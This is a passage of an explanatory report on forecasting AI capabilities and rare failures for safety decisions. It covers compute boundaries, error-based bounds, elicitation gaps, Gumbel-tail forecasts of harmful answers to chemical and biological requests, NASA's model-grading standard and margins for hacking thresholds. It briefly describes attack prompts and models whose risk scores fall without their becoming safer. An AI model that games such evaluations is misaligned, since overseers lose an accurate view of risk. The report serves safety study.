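Here *z* is the base-10 logarithm of the compute, *y*<sub>0</sub> is the lowest level of the S-shaped curve and *L* is its height. β is constrained to be non-negative, so extra compute can never lower the boundary.

An ordinary fit would run through the middle of the data. To get a curve near the top, Zhang and colleagues use the pinball loss, which charges 0.98 times the distance for a model above the curve but only 0.02 times the distance for one below. Suppose that 100 models used the same compute and 5 of them are above the curve. Raising the curve by a point saves 4.9 on those 5 and costs 1.9 on the other 95, so the fit moves up. When only 2 are above, the saving and the cost are both 1.96, and it stops. (They smooth the loss slightly to make the calculation more stable.)

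Zhang and colleagues could have fitted the highest score instead, but it tends to rise as people try more models, even if nothing else changes. It can also depend on a single outlier. Among the models built on Llama 3.2 1B, one scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues note that isolated results like this can come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked questions, though they didn't investigate this one. A safety team would have to investigate it, since a real jump in ability could look the same at first.

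The data consist of about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones, for models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the boundary is 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science).

### How well the boundary held for later models

Zhang and colleagues sorted the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, one ending in June 2024 and the three quarters after it. They fitted the boundary to each of the first three periods and checked it on the next. Coverage stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98% on GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and two collections of reasoning tasks, BBH and MuSR. On MATH, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many of the newer models exceeded the boundary in the earliest test.

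A later test covered about 2,400 models that weren't on the leaderboard, released as late as March 2026. The old boundaries still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks, with MATH again the main exception. This is good evidence for the method because the test included new model families and a longer gap between fitting and testing.

In a separate fit, the estimated MATH boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. The MMLU-Pro boundary also rose, from 15% to 52%, even though it was one of the four stable benchmarks. Developers may have trained later models of this size on more text, which would raise their compute and their scores without moving the compute boundary. But a test that compares one quarter with the next could also miss a slow drift.

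Averaged over all six benchmarks, the boundary's coverage error on later models was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. An error of 2.2 points is slightly more than the entire 2% of models that should exceed the boundary. If coverage is 96% instead of 98%, twice as many models as intended exceed the boundary, and the chance that at least one of ten independent models does so rises from 18% to 34%.

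A boundary of 100% for every model would have had a coverage error of exactly 2 points, better than the fitted curve's 2.2, but it would be useless. The pinball loss penalises such a boundary for being so far above most models, so a developer should look at both measures. Some of the fitted curve's errors must also have been in the dangerous direction, with the boundary too low, because a boundary that is too high can't miss the 98% target by more than 2 points.

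In their tests over time, Zhang and colleagues also avoided extrapolating, which is the hardest part of a safety forecast. They checked each boundary only at amounts of compute that occurred in both periods. A developer that plans to train a model with more compute than any earlier one would be relying on a part of the curve that these tests didn't cover. In a smaller set of frontier models, many of them closed, scores on the hardest version of GPQA rose clearly with compute, but scores on the hardest MATH problems and a mock mathematics contest did not.

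The 2% is also a share of all the models in the data, many of which are modified versions of the same few open models. The leaderboard data include over 600 built on Llama 3 8B. A leading laboratory's next model isn't a random draw from that population. Its developer is trying to outperform every other model at its level of compute, and may well have better methods than most of the people whose models set the boundary, so the chance that its score exceeds the boundary is probably well above 2%.

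### Nineteen past errors or fifty-nine

A developer can also get a bound from its past errors without assuming they follow a bell curve. Suppose it has *n* past errors, counting an error as positive when the true score was higher than the forecast. If the next error is equally likely to have any rank among all *n* + 1, it has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of being the largest. The developer can therefore use its new forecast plus the largest past error as a bound, and the true score has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of exceeding it. Reducing that chance to 5% requires 19 past errors, 2% requires 49 and 1% requires 99.

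Under this rule, the developer's margin in the first version of the hacking example was too small. The developer assumed that an error had a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding 8 points because only one of its twenty past errors had. If 8 points was the second-largest error, the chance that the next error is larger is 2/21, or nearly 10%. To keep that chance to about 5%, the developer should have used its largest past error as the margin.

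Even 19 errors don't give much assurance about the bound itself. The 5% is an average over all the records the developer might have had, including some whose errors were small by chance and would set the bound too low. With 19 independent errors, the developer can be only 62% confident (1 − 0.95<sup>19</sup>) that the largest covers at least 95% of future errors. Raising that confidence to 95% takes 59 errors, the smallest *n* for which 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> is at least 0.95.

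Nuclear engineers use the same calculation, known as Wilks' formula, to decide how many times to run a reactor simulation with randomly varied inputs. *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU* (Hallee, 2019) gives 59 runs for a 95/95 bound, which covers 95% of outcomes with 95% confidence, and 299 runs to cover 99% of outcomes with the same confidence. An engineer who uses the second-largest result as the bound, so that one extreme run doesn't set it, needs 93 runs for a 95/95 bound.

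Unlike an engineer, who can rerun a simulation, a forecaster has to wait for new models to collect more forecast errors. With a new record-setting model about every three months, collecting 19 errors on successive frontier models would take nearly five years, and collecting 59 nearly fifteen. A developer can gather errors faster by forecasting many benchmarks or including smaller models, but those errors may not resemble its errors in forecasting frontier models' hacking scores.

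*Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (Pal and Makai, 2005) criticises the 95/95 method because repeating the procedure can give a higher limit. With two independent sets of 59 runs, the second limit has an even chance of being higher than the first. If someone repeated the procedure and reported only the lowest limit, that limit would not have the stated confidence. A forecaster can make the same mistake, perhaps without noticing, by deciding which past forecasts are relevant after seeing their errors.

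### When past errors stop being a guide

The 1/(*n* + 1) rule requires the errors to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Nobody should be able to tell from the errors alone which forecasts were recent. The errors can follow any distribution, and they can be correlated as long as every order remains equally likely. The calculation of 59 also requires them to be independent.

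A developer can check for obvious failures of exchangeability. If the three largest of its 19 errors are also the three most recent, exchangeability is hard to believe, because the chance of that happening under exchangeability is only 1 in 969. Mixing lead times also breaks exchangeability, because the error of a longer forecast may not rank randomly among the errors of shorter ones.

A change in training recipe breaks exchangeability more seriously, because the next error then comes from a different process. The three changes in about six years implied a 22% chance of another within six months. Suppose the developer's bound has a 5% chance of failing if the recipe stays the same and, as a guess, a 50% chance if it changes. The total chance of failure is then about 15% (0.78 × 5% + 0.22 × 50%), three times the stated 5%. More or better data on the old recipe would reduce only the first term,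 and the second alone is 11%.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new type of recipe could raise their boundary. They expect that too many models would then exceed it in the next period, and they would refit it. Refitting works for a leaderboard, but a developer that had delayed its safeguards because of the boundary would learn of the change from models it had not prepared for.

### Scores that understate what a model can do

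All these calculations treat the measured score as the true outcome, but weak elicitation makes measured scores too low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the aim of elicitation as finding the score a motivated bad actor could reach with a similar amount of fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation. The difference between that score and the developer's measured score is often called the elicitation gap.

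A developer can't detect this gap from its forecasting errors. Suppose its testers always get 8 points less out of a model than a determined attacker would. The scores used to make and check its forecasts are all 8 points too low, so the errors look the same as they would with perfect elicitation. The 58.9% prediction limit is then a limit on what the testers will measure. The corresponding limit for the attacker is about 67%, well above the threshold.

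If elicitation improves over the period the data cover, the forecast could be biased in either direction. The fitted trend includes this improvement, so extending the trend assumes that elicitation will keep improving at the same rate. The forecast could be too high if testers have run out of ways to improve elicitation, or too low if attackers find better methods.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of base and post-trained models suggests that the gap between them depends on the task. Base models were already close to the post-trained boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. The study didn't include a hacking benchmark, but hacking may be more like mathematics than a knowledge test, because it takes many steps of reasoning and is easy to check automatically. A developer that finds a small gap on a knowledge test therefore shouldn't assume the gap is also small for hacking.

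Tools can matter as much as training. Pimpale and colleagues' low- and high-elicitation forecasts for SWE-bench Verified differed by 33 points, which is more than most of the forecasting errors in their backtest, though the difference is between two forecasts and was not measured. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it is a claim about one test setup. A record that mixes scores from different setups has the same weakness, because a change of tools can look like a change in the model.

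*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating evaluation results as lower bounds and keeping conservative margins. That is sensible, but a lower bound of 50% doesn't show whether the true capability is below 60%. The developer also needs to estimate the gap between the measured score and the true capability. It could give a specialist team several months with an older model, compare the result with the original score, and add the difference to its new bound. However, one older model provides only one observation, and the gap may be larger or smaller for the next model.

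The DeepMind paper points out that there is always some way to improve a model's performance, so a developer has no natural place to stop. One option is to put in more effort than any attacker would, but the paper describes this as probably too conservative and leaves open how much effort is right. Dangerous-capability tests can also err in either direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate risk, partly because they usually test individual tools and not the whole process in which someone would use them.

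### Failures too rare to appear in testing

Upper bounds also matter for a finished model, because users will send it far more requests than its developer can test. Even if 1,000 test requests produce no harmful answer, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such failures before they happen. They estimate the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer to each test request. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but some are larger than others, and the largest ones tend to grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. To extrapolate them, the researchers convert each probability into a score ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). They then assume that, near the top, the share *S* of requests with a higher score follows a straight line:

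ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The Gumbel-tail method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to rarer requests. It is named after a distribution from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of requests each have at least a one-in-a-million (10<sup>−6</sup>) chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 10<sup>−4</sup> chance. The exponent fell by a third, from 6 to 4, when the requests became ten times rarer. On a straight line, it falls by a third again at each further step, to 2.67 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000. The worst request in a deployment of 100,000 is therefore forecast to have about a 1 in 60 chance of producing a harmful answer, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for the worst request in a test of 1,000.

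Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get Claude models to give instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared their forecasts with a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts their average errors into factors:

| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Bell curve |
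|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any one request | Off by a factor of 47 | 235 |
| Share of requests with a probability above a set level | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer across all requests | 19 | 330 |

An error of a factor of 47 is large, but the probabilities span many orders of magnitude. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. In a smaller experiment that looked for useful instructions anywhere in a reply, the average error was a factor of about 1.5. At least one harmful answer can be likely even when each request is very unlikely to produce one. If each of 500,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is more than 99%.

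The Gumbel-tail forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. The method is therefore somewhat cautious, but its forecasts are much closer to central estimates than to upper bounds that would be exceeded only 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as something to add. A developer could add rough ones by recording the factor by which each forecast was wrong, then multiplying each new forecast by the largest of 19 past underestimates.

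The errors must again be exchangeable, and later work suggests that they often won't be. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was about 60 times too low even though the deployment set was only eight times as large as the test set.

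The forecast can be cautious on some data and dangerously low on others. Random error in the ten highest scores usually pushes it up a little. But if the true curve bends upwards beyond the test set, the straight-line forecast will be too low. The error can be much worse if deployment includes a rare kind of request that the test missed. In one experiment, attack prompts written by an optimisation program made up 0.32% of all prompts. A random test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the model's responses to ordinary prompts contain no information about how it responds to attack prompts, no statistical method can use them to predict those responses.

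Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tuned the models to make the forecasts more accurate. In that experiment, fine-tuning cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 and made the worst failures far less likely. They warn that a model trained this way may get lower risk scores without becoming safer, and suggest checking it with tests not used in training.

Jones and colleagues assumed that deployment requests would come from the same distribution as the test requests, and their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. The first assumption is doubtful for deliberate misuse because attackers adapt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the need to extrapolate, but only for requests the developer knows to try. For any given request, the researchers create an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more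 often, then correct the count for the difference between the versions. They can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of producing one harmful answer.

### What a wide bound costs

The 62% tolerance limit, based on 20 past errors, would require the developer to have its stronger safeguards ready. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the next model has about a 2% chance of scoring above 60%, so the developer would be preparing needlessly about 98% of the time. Preparing anyway may be worthwhile if the capability is dangerous enough, but it uses resources, and a developer that repeatedly prepares for nothing may stop trusting the bound.

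The bound is this high partly because it is based on little data. Hallee simulated the 59-run bound 10,000 times using results drawn from a bell curve, and it averaged 41% above the true 95th percentile. Using the fourth-largest of 153 results reduced the excess to 21%. For the developer's errors, the true 95th percentile is 8.2 points above the forecast, so the 59-error bound would average 11.6 points above it and the 153-error bound 9.9. With a central estimate of 50%, only the 153-error bound of these two would usually keep the forecast below the threshold, and only by a small margin.

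If the developer wants a very small chance that the bound fails, the bound may not rule out any score. With fewer than 99 past forecast errors, the developer can't get a 1% bound from the 1/(*n* + 1) rule, and the only bound certain to hold is a score of 100%. Assuming that the errors follow a bell curve can give a lower bound, but that bound depends on the curve's shape where the developer has no data. A limit on task length set at a low success rate has the same problem, because it is longer than any task in the test suite.

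A developer can check a shorter forecast sooner, so the developer's track record grows faster, and the recipe has less time to change. Shortening the forecast from six months to three lowers the chance of a regime change from 22% to 12%, and it lowers the total chance that the developer's 5% bound fails from about 15% to 10%.

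## Grading a forecast by NASA's standard for models and simulations

Anyone who acts on a bound with a stated 5% chance of failure also needs to know where the test scores came from, whether anyone checked the fitting software, and how far the next model lies outside the range of the old ones. The bound doesn't show any of this. NASA has a standard for reporting this kind of information about its own models and simulations.

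The standard goes back to the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on re-entry in 2003, killing its crew of seven. The accident investigators recommended that NASA develop and validate computer models of debris damage to a shuttle's heat protection. A 2004 follow-up report called for an agency-wide standard for models and simulations, and NASA issued the first permanent version in 2008. *The NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* (Zang, 2010) recounts this history and quotes another review from the period, which warned that in human space flight "experience and instinct are poor substitutes for careful analysis of uncertainty".

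The current version, NASA-STD-7009B, is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024). It has 43 requirements, most of them for keeping or reporting records. In a handbook for applying it, NASA (2026) explains that the agency depends on models more than most industries do, because many of its missions are one of a kind and it can seldom test a whole system in flight. An AI developer is in a similar position with a model it hasn't trained. (ASME adapted several of the standard's ideas for V&V 40.)

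### How critical the decision is

As in V&V 40, the engineer first grades the consequence of a wrong decision and the model's influence on it. Each has five levels, and their combination gives a colour:

| Influence of the model | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 4: Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
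| 3: Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 2: Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1: Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Models in the red boxes are clear candidates for following the whole standard. For models in the yellow boxes, the project's managers and NASA's technical authority decide together whether to apply it. There is no strong reason to apply it to models in the green boxes.

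The developer with the 60% hacking threshold has tested its earlier models, and good test data on similar systems would normally lower the forecast's influence from 5 to 4. But the forecast already uses those tests, so counting them as separate support would count them twice. Either way, the decision is red if the consequence is significant or catastrophic. Tests during training could lower the influence to 3, which would make the decision yellow if the consequence is significant but leave it red if the consequence is catastrophic.

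### Eleven factors and five levels

NASA grades how people built a model on five capability factors and how they used it on six results factors. Each grade runs from 0, which means insufficient evidence, to 4. A model has to meet every condition of a level, with no partial credit. Six of the factors matter most for a forecast:

| Factor | What it covers | Level 1 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | A record that traces the data used to build the model from their source to their final form | Informal records cover some of the data | All data trace back to the real system, with acceptable accuracy and uncertainty |
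| Verification | How far the model meets its own specifications, including whether the software works | Informal checks, with some documentation | Reliable checks cover the whole model, and every error is within the project's limits |
| Validation | How accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses | The concept is correct and addresses a clearly stated problem | Results agree with the real system over its full range of operation |
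| Use assessment | Whether the model is acceptable for the proposed use | Type, purpose and assumptions fit, but the use is new or very different from earlier ones | The use is within the domain of validation and nearly identical to earlier ones |
| Uncertainty characterization | The sources of uncertainty, their size and their effect on the results | The analyst names the sources and describes them in words | A statistical analysis covers all results and all known sources |
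| Results robustness | How thoroughly the analyst knows the effect of each variable on the results | Estimates by analogy with similar problems | Measured effects for most variables, including nearly all of the most important |

One of the other five factors is input pedigree, a similar record for the data that go into a particular run. The remaining four are technical review and process management, each counted once for building the model and once for using it.

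For validation, a model reaches level 2 if its results agree with measurements from a similar system, and level 3 if they agree with the real system in a representative environment. It must meet the conditions for level 1 before it can reach any higher level, so a good record of predictions doesn't make up for an unsound concept.

NASA sets no minimum grades. Each project chooses its own thresholds and has to report any shortfall to the people making the decision.

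### Outside the domain of validation

The domain of validation is the region of inputs over which a model's results have agreed well with measurements. Anyone who uses a model outside this domain must attach a warning, which NASA calls a placard, to the model and its results. The placard states which limit the user exceeded, by how much, and how this is likely to affect the results.

NASA accepts that exploration and research often require using a model outside the domain where it has been tested. The underlying physics and the known sources of error then matter more, and engineers should take every opportunity to extend the domain with further tests. If a prediction outside the domain later proves correct, they can extend the domain to include it.

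In discussing these limits, the handbook describes a model of how much electricity the International Space Station's solar panels can supply, given how parts of the station shade them. The model simplifies the station's shape and largely omits the Sun's apparent width and light reflected from nearby equipment. Its results still agreed well with video and electrical measurements from orbit. NASA gives it level 4 for validation despite the simplifications because engineers checked the results over the station's full range of operation. A capability forecaster can't check forecasts over the full range because every stronger AI model extends it.

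### What the handbook says about AI

The handbook's section on AI, 4.5.3, is mainly about AI models that engineers use to predict how a real system will respond, such as a neural network that replaces a slow physics simulation. NASA says that reviewers can often evaluate these models like other statistical models, by examining the source of the training data, the choices made in building the model, and its performance on data independent of the training data. The standard may apply less to tools such as chatbots and notetakers, which don't predict a system's response. The section doesn't discuss how to predict what an AI model will be able to do.

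Much of the advice still applies to capability forecasts. NASA suggests showing that there are enough data to fit every parameter, that the data cover both normal and abnormal conditions, and that someone has checked for coincidental patterns. For a forecaster, abnormal conditions would include changes in the training recipe, which are rare. The negative weight on school mathematics in Ruan and colleagues' law for agents looks like a coincidental pattern.

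NASA also warns that users may be unable to inspect a commercial AI model or its training data, and that even "open" models often come without the data. Forecasters who pool other developers' models have the same problem.

A scaling law or trend line does fall within the standard's scope, because the handbook lists regression models fitted to empirical data among the types of model it covers. (The FDA's 2023 guidance for medical devices would exclude both.)

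### A loss forecast

The first example is a hypothetical developer's forecast of its next model's pretraining loss. The developer is keeping its recipe unchanged. It has logged every run in its ladder and repeated several with different random seeds. It has used the same method to forecast the loss of three earlier large runs, each to within 0.5%. The next run will use three times the compute of the largest of these. Colleagues have reviewed the forecast under the company's formal rules.

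The author, not NASA, applied the standard to assign the grades in this example and the next, and another reviewer could reasonably raise or lower several of them by one level.

| Factor | Grade | Reason | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | 3 | Every loss traces to a logged run, but of a smaller model | Losses from the early part of the large run |
| Verification | 2 | Documented tests of the fitting software, with many starting points | A more rigorous test of the whole process by a second team |
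| Validation | 2 | Good agreement with three earlier runs, which are similar systems | Agreement with the new run at several points during training |
| Use assessment | 3 | Same recipe and purpose, but more compute than any earlier forecast covered | An accurate forecast for a run of the planned size |
| Input pedigree | 4 | The inputs are the planned model size and amount of text, which the developer sets | Already at the top |
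| Uncertainty characterization | 2 | Covers random variation and the range of curves that fit well, but only one equation | A single interval that also covers other equations |
| Results robustness | 4 | The developer can calculate the effect of every input and constant | Already at the top |
| Technical review (both stages) | 2 | Favourable formal review inside the company | Favourable review by outsiders who can see the ladder |
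| Process management (both stages) | 2 | Formal roles and version control | Measurements of how well staff follow the rules |

The validation grade depends on what counts as the real system, which NASA allows to be anything from one specific system to a whole class. If the real system is the next model alone, the earlier runs are similar systems and the grade is 2. If it is all of the developer's runs with this recipe, the same three forecasts could justify a 3.

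The use assessment applies only to predicting loss. If the developer used the same forecast to claim that the AI system will stay below its hacking threshold, the grade would fall to 0, because even level 1 requires a model that can produce the desired output.

Even for predicting loss, the forecast would need a placard stating that the run uses three times the compute of any run in the domain of validation. The placard should also describe the possible effect. If the next run were the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples, a loss 0.5% below the forecast would be equivalent to training with about 2.5 times the compute, according to the refitted Chinchilla constants.

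### A task-horizon forecast

The second example is a forecast that a researcher working alone makes from METR's published figures. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and assumes a doubling time of 4.3 months. The horizon in February 2027 would then be 83 hours (12 × 2<sup>12/4.3</sup>).

| Factor | Grade | Reason | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | 2 | METR documents its tasks and estimates their errors, but many of the longest have no recorded human times | Human times for the long tasks |
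| Verification | 1 | The researcher has checked the arithmetic but not METR's fitting software, which contained a mistake until March 2026 | Documented tests on simulated agents with known horizons |
| Validation | 0 | No established explanation for the rate of doubling | A tested explanation, then accurate one-year forecasts recorded in advance |
| Use assessment | 1 | The purpose fits, but the result is far above the horizons that METR can measure | Longer tasks, and accurate shorter forecasts at that length |
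| Input pedigree | 4 | The only input is a date | Already at the top |
| Uncertainty characterization | 2 | The researcher combines the extremes of the starting horizon and the doubling time | An interval that also allows for a change of recipe |
| Results robustness | 4 | The effects of the starting horizon and the doubling time are easy to calculate | Already at the top |
| Technical review (both stages) | 0 | Outsiders have examined METR's trend, with mixed verdicts, but nobody has reviewed this forecast | A favourable review of the data, software and record |
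| Process management (both stages) | 1 | Informal notes and dated copies of the data | A written and approved procedure |

The 0 for validation is a strict reading, and a lenient reviewer might give as much as 2. For good agreement, NASA requires at least some overlap between the uncertainty intervals of the prediction and the measurement. In the one-year backtest, the seven-month trend would pass that test even though its central forecast was only about a quarter of the measured horizon. NASA recommends setting the criteria for agreement before the comparison, which would help if the forecaster included a limit on the size of the miss.

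The 2 for uncertainty reflects how carefully the forecaster worked out the uncertainty, not how large it is. The forecast ranges from 17 hours, using the low end of Opus 4.6's interval and a seven-month doubling time, to about 665 hours, using the high end and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The loss forecast has a far narrower range but gets the same grade.

The researcher would have to state on this forecast's placard that the central figure is about five times 16 hours, the point above which METR's measurements become unreliable. The researcher should also note there that the recipe may change. At the rate of three changes in six years, the chance of at least one within the year is about 39% (1 − *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>).

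### A standard written for physical systems

NASA developed the standard mainly for models that support the design, manufacture and operation of its own systems. A trend line, unlike a thermal model or the blood-pump model, has no physical law to support it outside the range of its data.

A strict reviewer could apply this objection to the loss forecast too. The terms of the equation have a plausible interpretation, but nobody derived its constants from a law of nature. If the reviewer decided that the concept fails level 1 for this reason, the forecast would get a 0 for validation however many runs it had predicted correctly. That seems too harsh for a method with a good record of forecasts made in advance. Still, the rule is useful because it makes forecasters explain why a trend should continue. The loss forecaster can answer that the recipe is unchanged and that experiments have varied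 model size and the amount of text separately. The task-horizon forecaster can say only that horizons have kept doubling over time, and time itself doesn't cause the progress.

The standard also makes simple models look better than they are. JPL, the NASA centre that runs many of its robotic missions, pointed out that documenting every input is a challenge for a simulation with thousands of parameters. The task-horizon forecast gets a 4 for input pedigree because its only input is a date. It gets a 4 for robustness because it has only two other numbers, and the effect of changing them is easy to calculate. For example, shortening the doubling time by 10% raises the result from 83 to 103 hours. The equation leaves out the causes of progress, such as compute, data and post-training, so the grades don't cover them.

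### Rigour and credibility

In the first version of the standard, which Zang quotes, the scale rated the results and the rigour of the process behind them, on the premise that more rigour generally makes results more credible, other things being equal. That version stated that the scale "does not purport to measure credibility", and the 2024 version also says that nobody can assess credibility directly.

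A forecast can get high grades and still be wrong. A reviewer in 2022 might well have graded the original Chinchilla equation highly for data and uncertainty, before anyone found the error in its fitting. A forecast with poor grades can also turn out to be right, so it would be a mistake to convert the grades into a probability that the forecast will hold.

The 2008 version combined its eight factors into an overall score. NASA now advises against combining the grades, and the task-horizon forecast shows why. It got a 0 for validation, but its average over all eleven factors is about 1.5, which might pass for modest but adequate support. Two easy 4s contribute half of the total.

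### Why half of NASA's centres objected

In 2008, NASA asked its ten centres whether they agreed with adopting the standard, and five did not. According to Zang, their main objections were that its scope was unclear, that it shouldn't include a scale, that the documentation would be a heavy burden, and that NASA should issue guidance instead of requirements.

NASA added the colour-coded matrix to clarify the scope. NASA's chief engineer insisted on keeping the scale. Supporters replied that the documentation was a burden only for teams with immature processes, and that guidance alone wouldn't satisfy the recommendations made after *Columbia*. NASA then issued the standard but left each programme to decide whether to require it, and it still applies only where a programme or office does so.

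The scale remained controversial, and Zang reports that it dominated every discussion of the standard. Some people found it too vague, and others preferred a checklist. The cost may have been less of a problem than critics feared, since Lockheed Martin estimated that compliance would add 1% to the cost of its modelling projects. But the company already had the highest rating for mature processes, so its estimate is weak evidence of what compliance would cost a small AI safety team. NASA's centres were quite willing to impose the standard on contractors but very reluctant to follow it themselves.

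JPL's staff complained more specifically that they would rather review numerical results than translate them into levels. That is a reasonable complaint for capability forecasts, because a typical backtest error of 10 points is more useful to a developer judging its margin than a validation grade of 2. But the developer can have both, since NASA requires a statement about uncertainty alongside the grades. The grades also cover faults that a backtest can miss, such as test scores that nobody can trace.

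### Reporting a weak forecast

NASA's safety advisory panel made the best argument for a common scale. It recommended classifying models the same way across the agency, so that "high confidence" would mean the same thing at every centre. One member said that when an engineer at one centre called a risk a "3", engineers elsewhere should picture the same thing. AI developers could use a similar scale. If two of them each call a model "very unlikely" to cross a threshold, a regulator can't tell from the words that one claim is backed by three accurate forecasts and the other by a line fitted to public data.

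Even low grades provide this benefit. The task-horizon forecaster's 0 for validation and 1 for verification show which work is missing, and the verification is much easier to fix. The reporting rules also make it harder to leave a weakness out. A forecaster can give a numerical estimate of the uncertainty, describe it in words, or state clearly that no estimate is available. Zang notes that engineers are most reluctant to choose the last option. That reluctance is probably useful, because it gives developers a good reason to produce an estimate rather than admit in a safety case that they have none.

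Grades are easier to manipulate if the developer sets the thresholds after seeing them. NASA has projects record their thresholds as part of a model's acceptance criteria. For a red decision, the hacking developer might require at least a 3 for both validation and uncertainty. Both forecasts would then fall short. The rules would still allow the developer to use either one, but its staff would have to report each shortfall to whoever makes the decision and describe, at least roughly, how it could affect the result.

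## Turning a forecast into a safety margin

After grading its forecast, a developer must still decide how close a model may come to the threshold before the stronger safeguards must be ready. If it tests its models at regular intervals, the forecast only has to cover the time until the next result.

### Three factors multiplied together

Task horizons grow by multiplication, so the simplest margin is a ratio. It is the threshold divided by the highest measurement at which the developer can still afford to wait:

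required margin = growth during the gap × measurement error × allowance for better elicitation

The growth is 2<sup>*g*/*d*</sup>, where *g* is the length of the gap and *d* is the doubling time, both in days. Suppose measured horizons could be too low by a factor of two, an error that the choice of tasks alone can cause. The elicitation factor is set to 1 in the table, which leaves elicitation out for now. The doubling times come from METR's original trend, several recent estimates of four months, and METR's fastest rate.

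| Doubling time | Growth in 91 days | Margin | Growth in 182 days | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 122 days (four months) | 1.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 89 days | 2.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 8.3 |

Suppose the developer in the hacking example restates its cyber threshold as a 50% horizon of 40 hours on hacking tasks. If the horizon doubles every four months and the developer tests every 91 days, it can wait for the next test only if its best model's measured horizon is below about 12 hours (40/3.4). If it tests every six months, the limit is about 7 hours.

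The allowance for elicitation is the hardest factor to estimate. A modest allowance of 1.5 would raise the margin from 3.4 to 5.0 and lower the limit from 12 hours to 8. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded once in ten tries, because such a model could probably be improved easily. On a curve like the one METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, the 10% horizon is 39 times the 50% horizon. An allowance of 1.5 could therefore be far too small, though nobody has measured performance on tasks that long.

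The twofold allowance for measurement error may also be too small. The top of Opus 4.6's confidence interval is 5.5 times its central estimate, and using that ratio instead would raise the margin from 3.4 to 9.2.

Multiplying several cautious factors can give an excessive margin, because the worst cases seldom coincide. If factors of 2 and 1.5 were both one-in-twenty limits on independent random errors that follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the combined limit would be about 2.2 instead of 3. Using this smaller limit is risky for elicitation, because weak elicitation always makes the measurement too low. The developer should therefore treat it as a bias and multiply.

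### How long the gap really is

The gap is longer than the interval between tests, because testing takes time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a target of about a month for a full assessment. A developer that tests every 91 days may therefore be relying on a result that is four months old. With a four-month doubling time, its margin should be 4.0 instead of 3.4.

The time needed to build safeguards matters far more. If the developer starts building only after a bad result, and the work takes nine months, the gap grows to about 13 months and the margin to a factor of 19. With a threshold of 40 hours, the developer would then have to start building once a model measured about 2 hours. The smaller margins are enough only if the safeguards are already available or the developer will stop training and block access to the model until they are.

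A regime change makes the growth factor too small. If the rate of progress doubles on the first day of a 91-day gap, the effect is the same as doubling the gap, so the margin rises from 3.4 to 5.6. If the rate doubles halfway through, the margin rises to 4.3. A sudden twofold jump on top of the old trend would require a margin of 6.7. The chance of a regime change in three months is about 12%, so a developer that accepts only a 5% chance of being unprepared can't leave regime changes out of its margin unless it has reason to think that most will be small.

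### From hours to harm

The 40-hour threshold is the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody has established a link between a task horizon and a level of hacking ability that would cause serious harm, so the threshold is arbitrary even if the developer computes the margin carefully.

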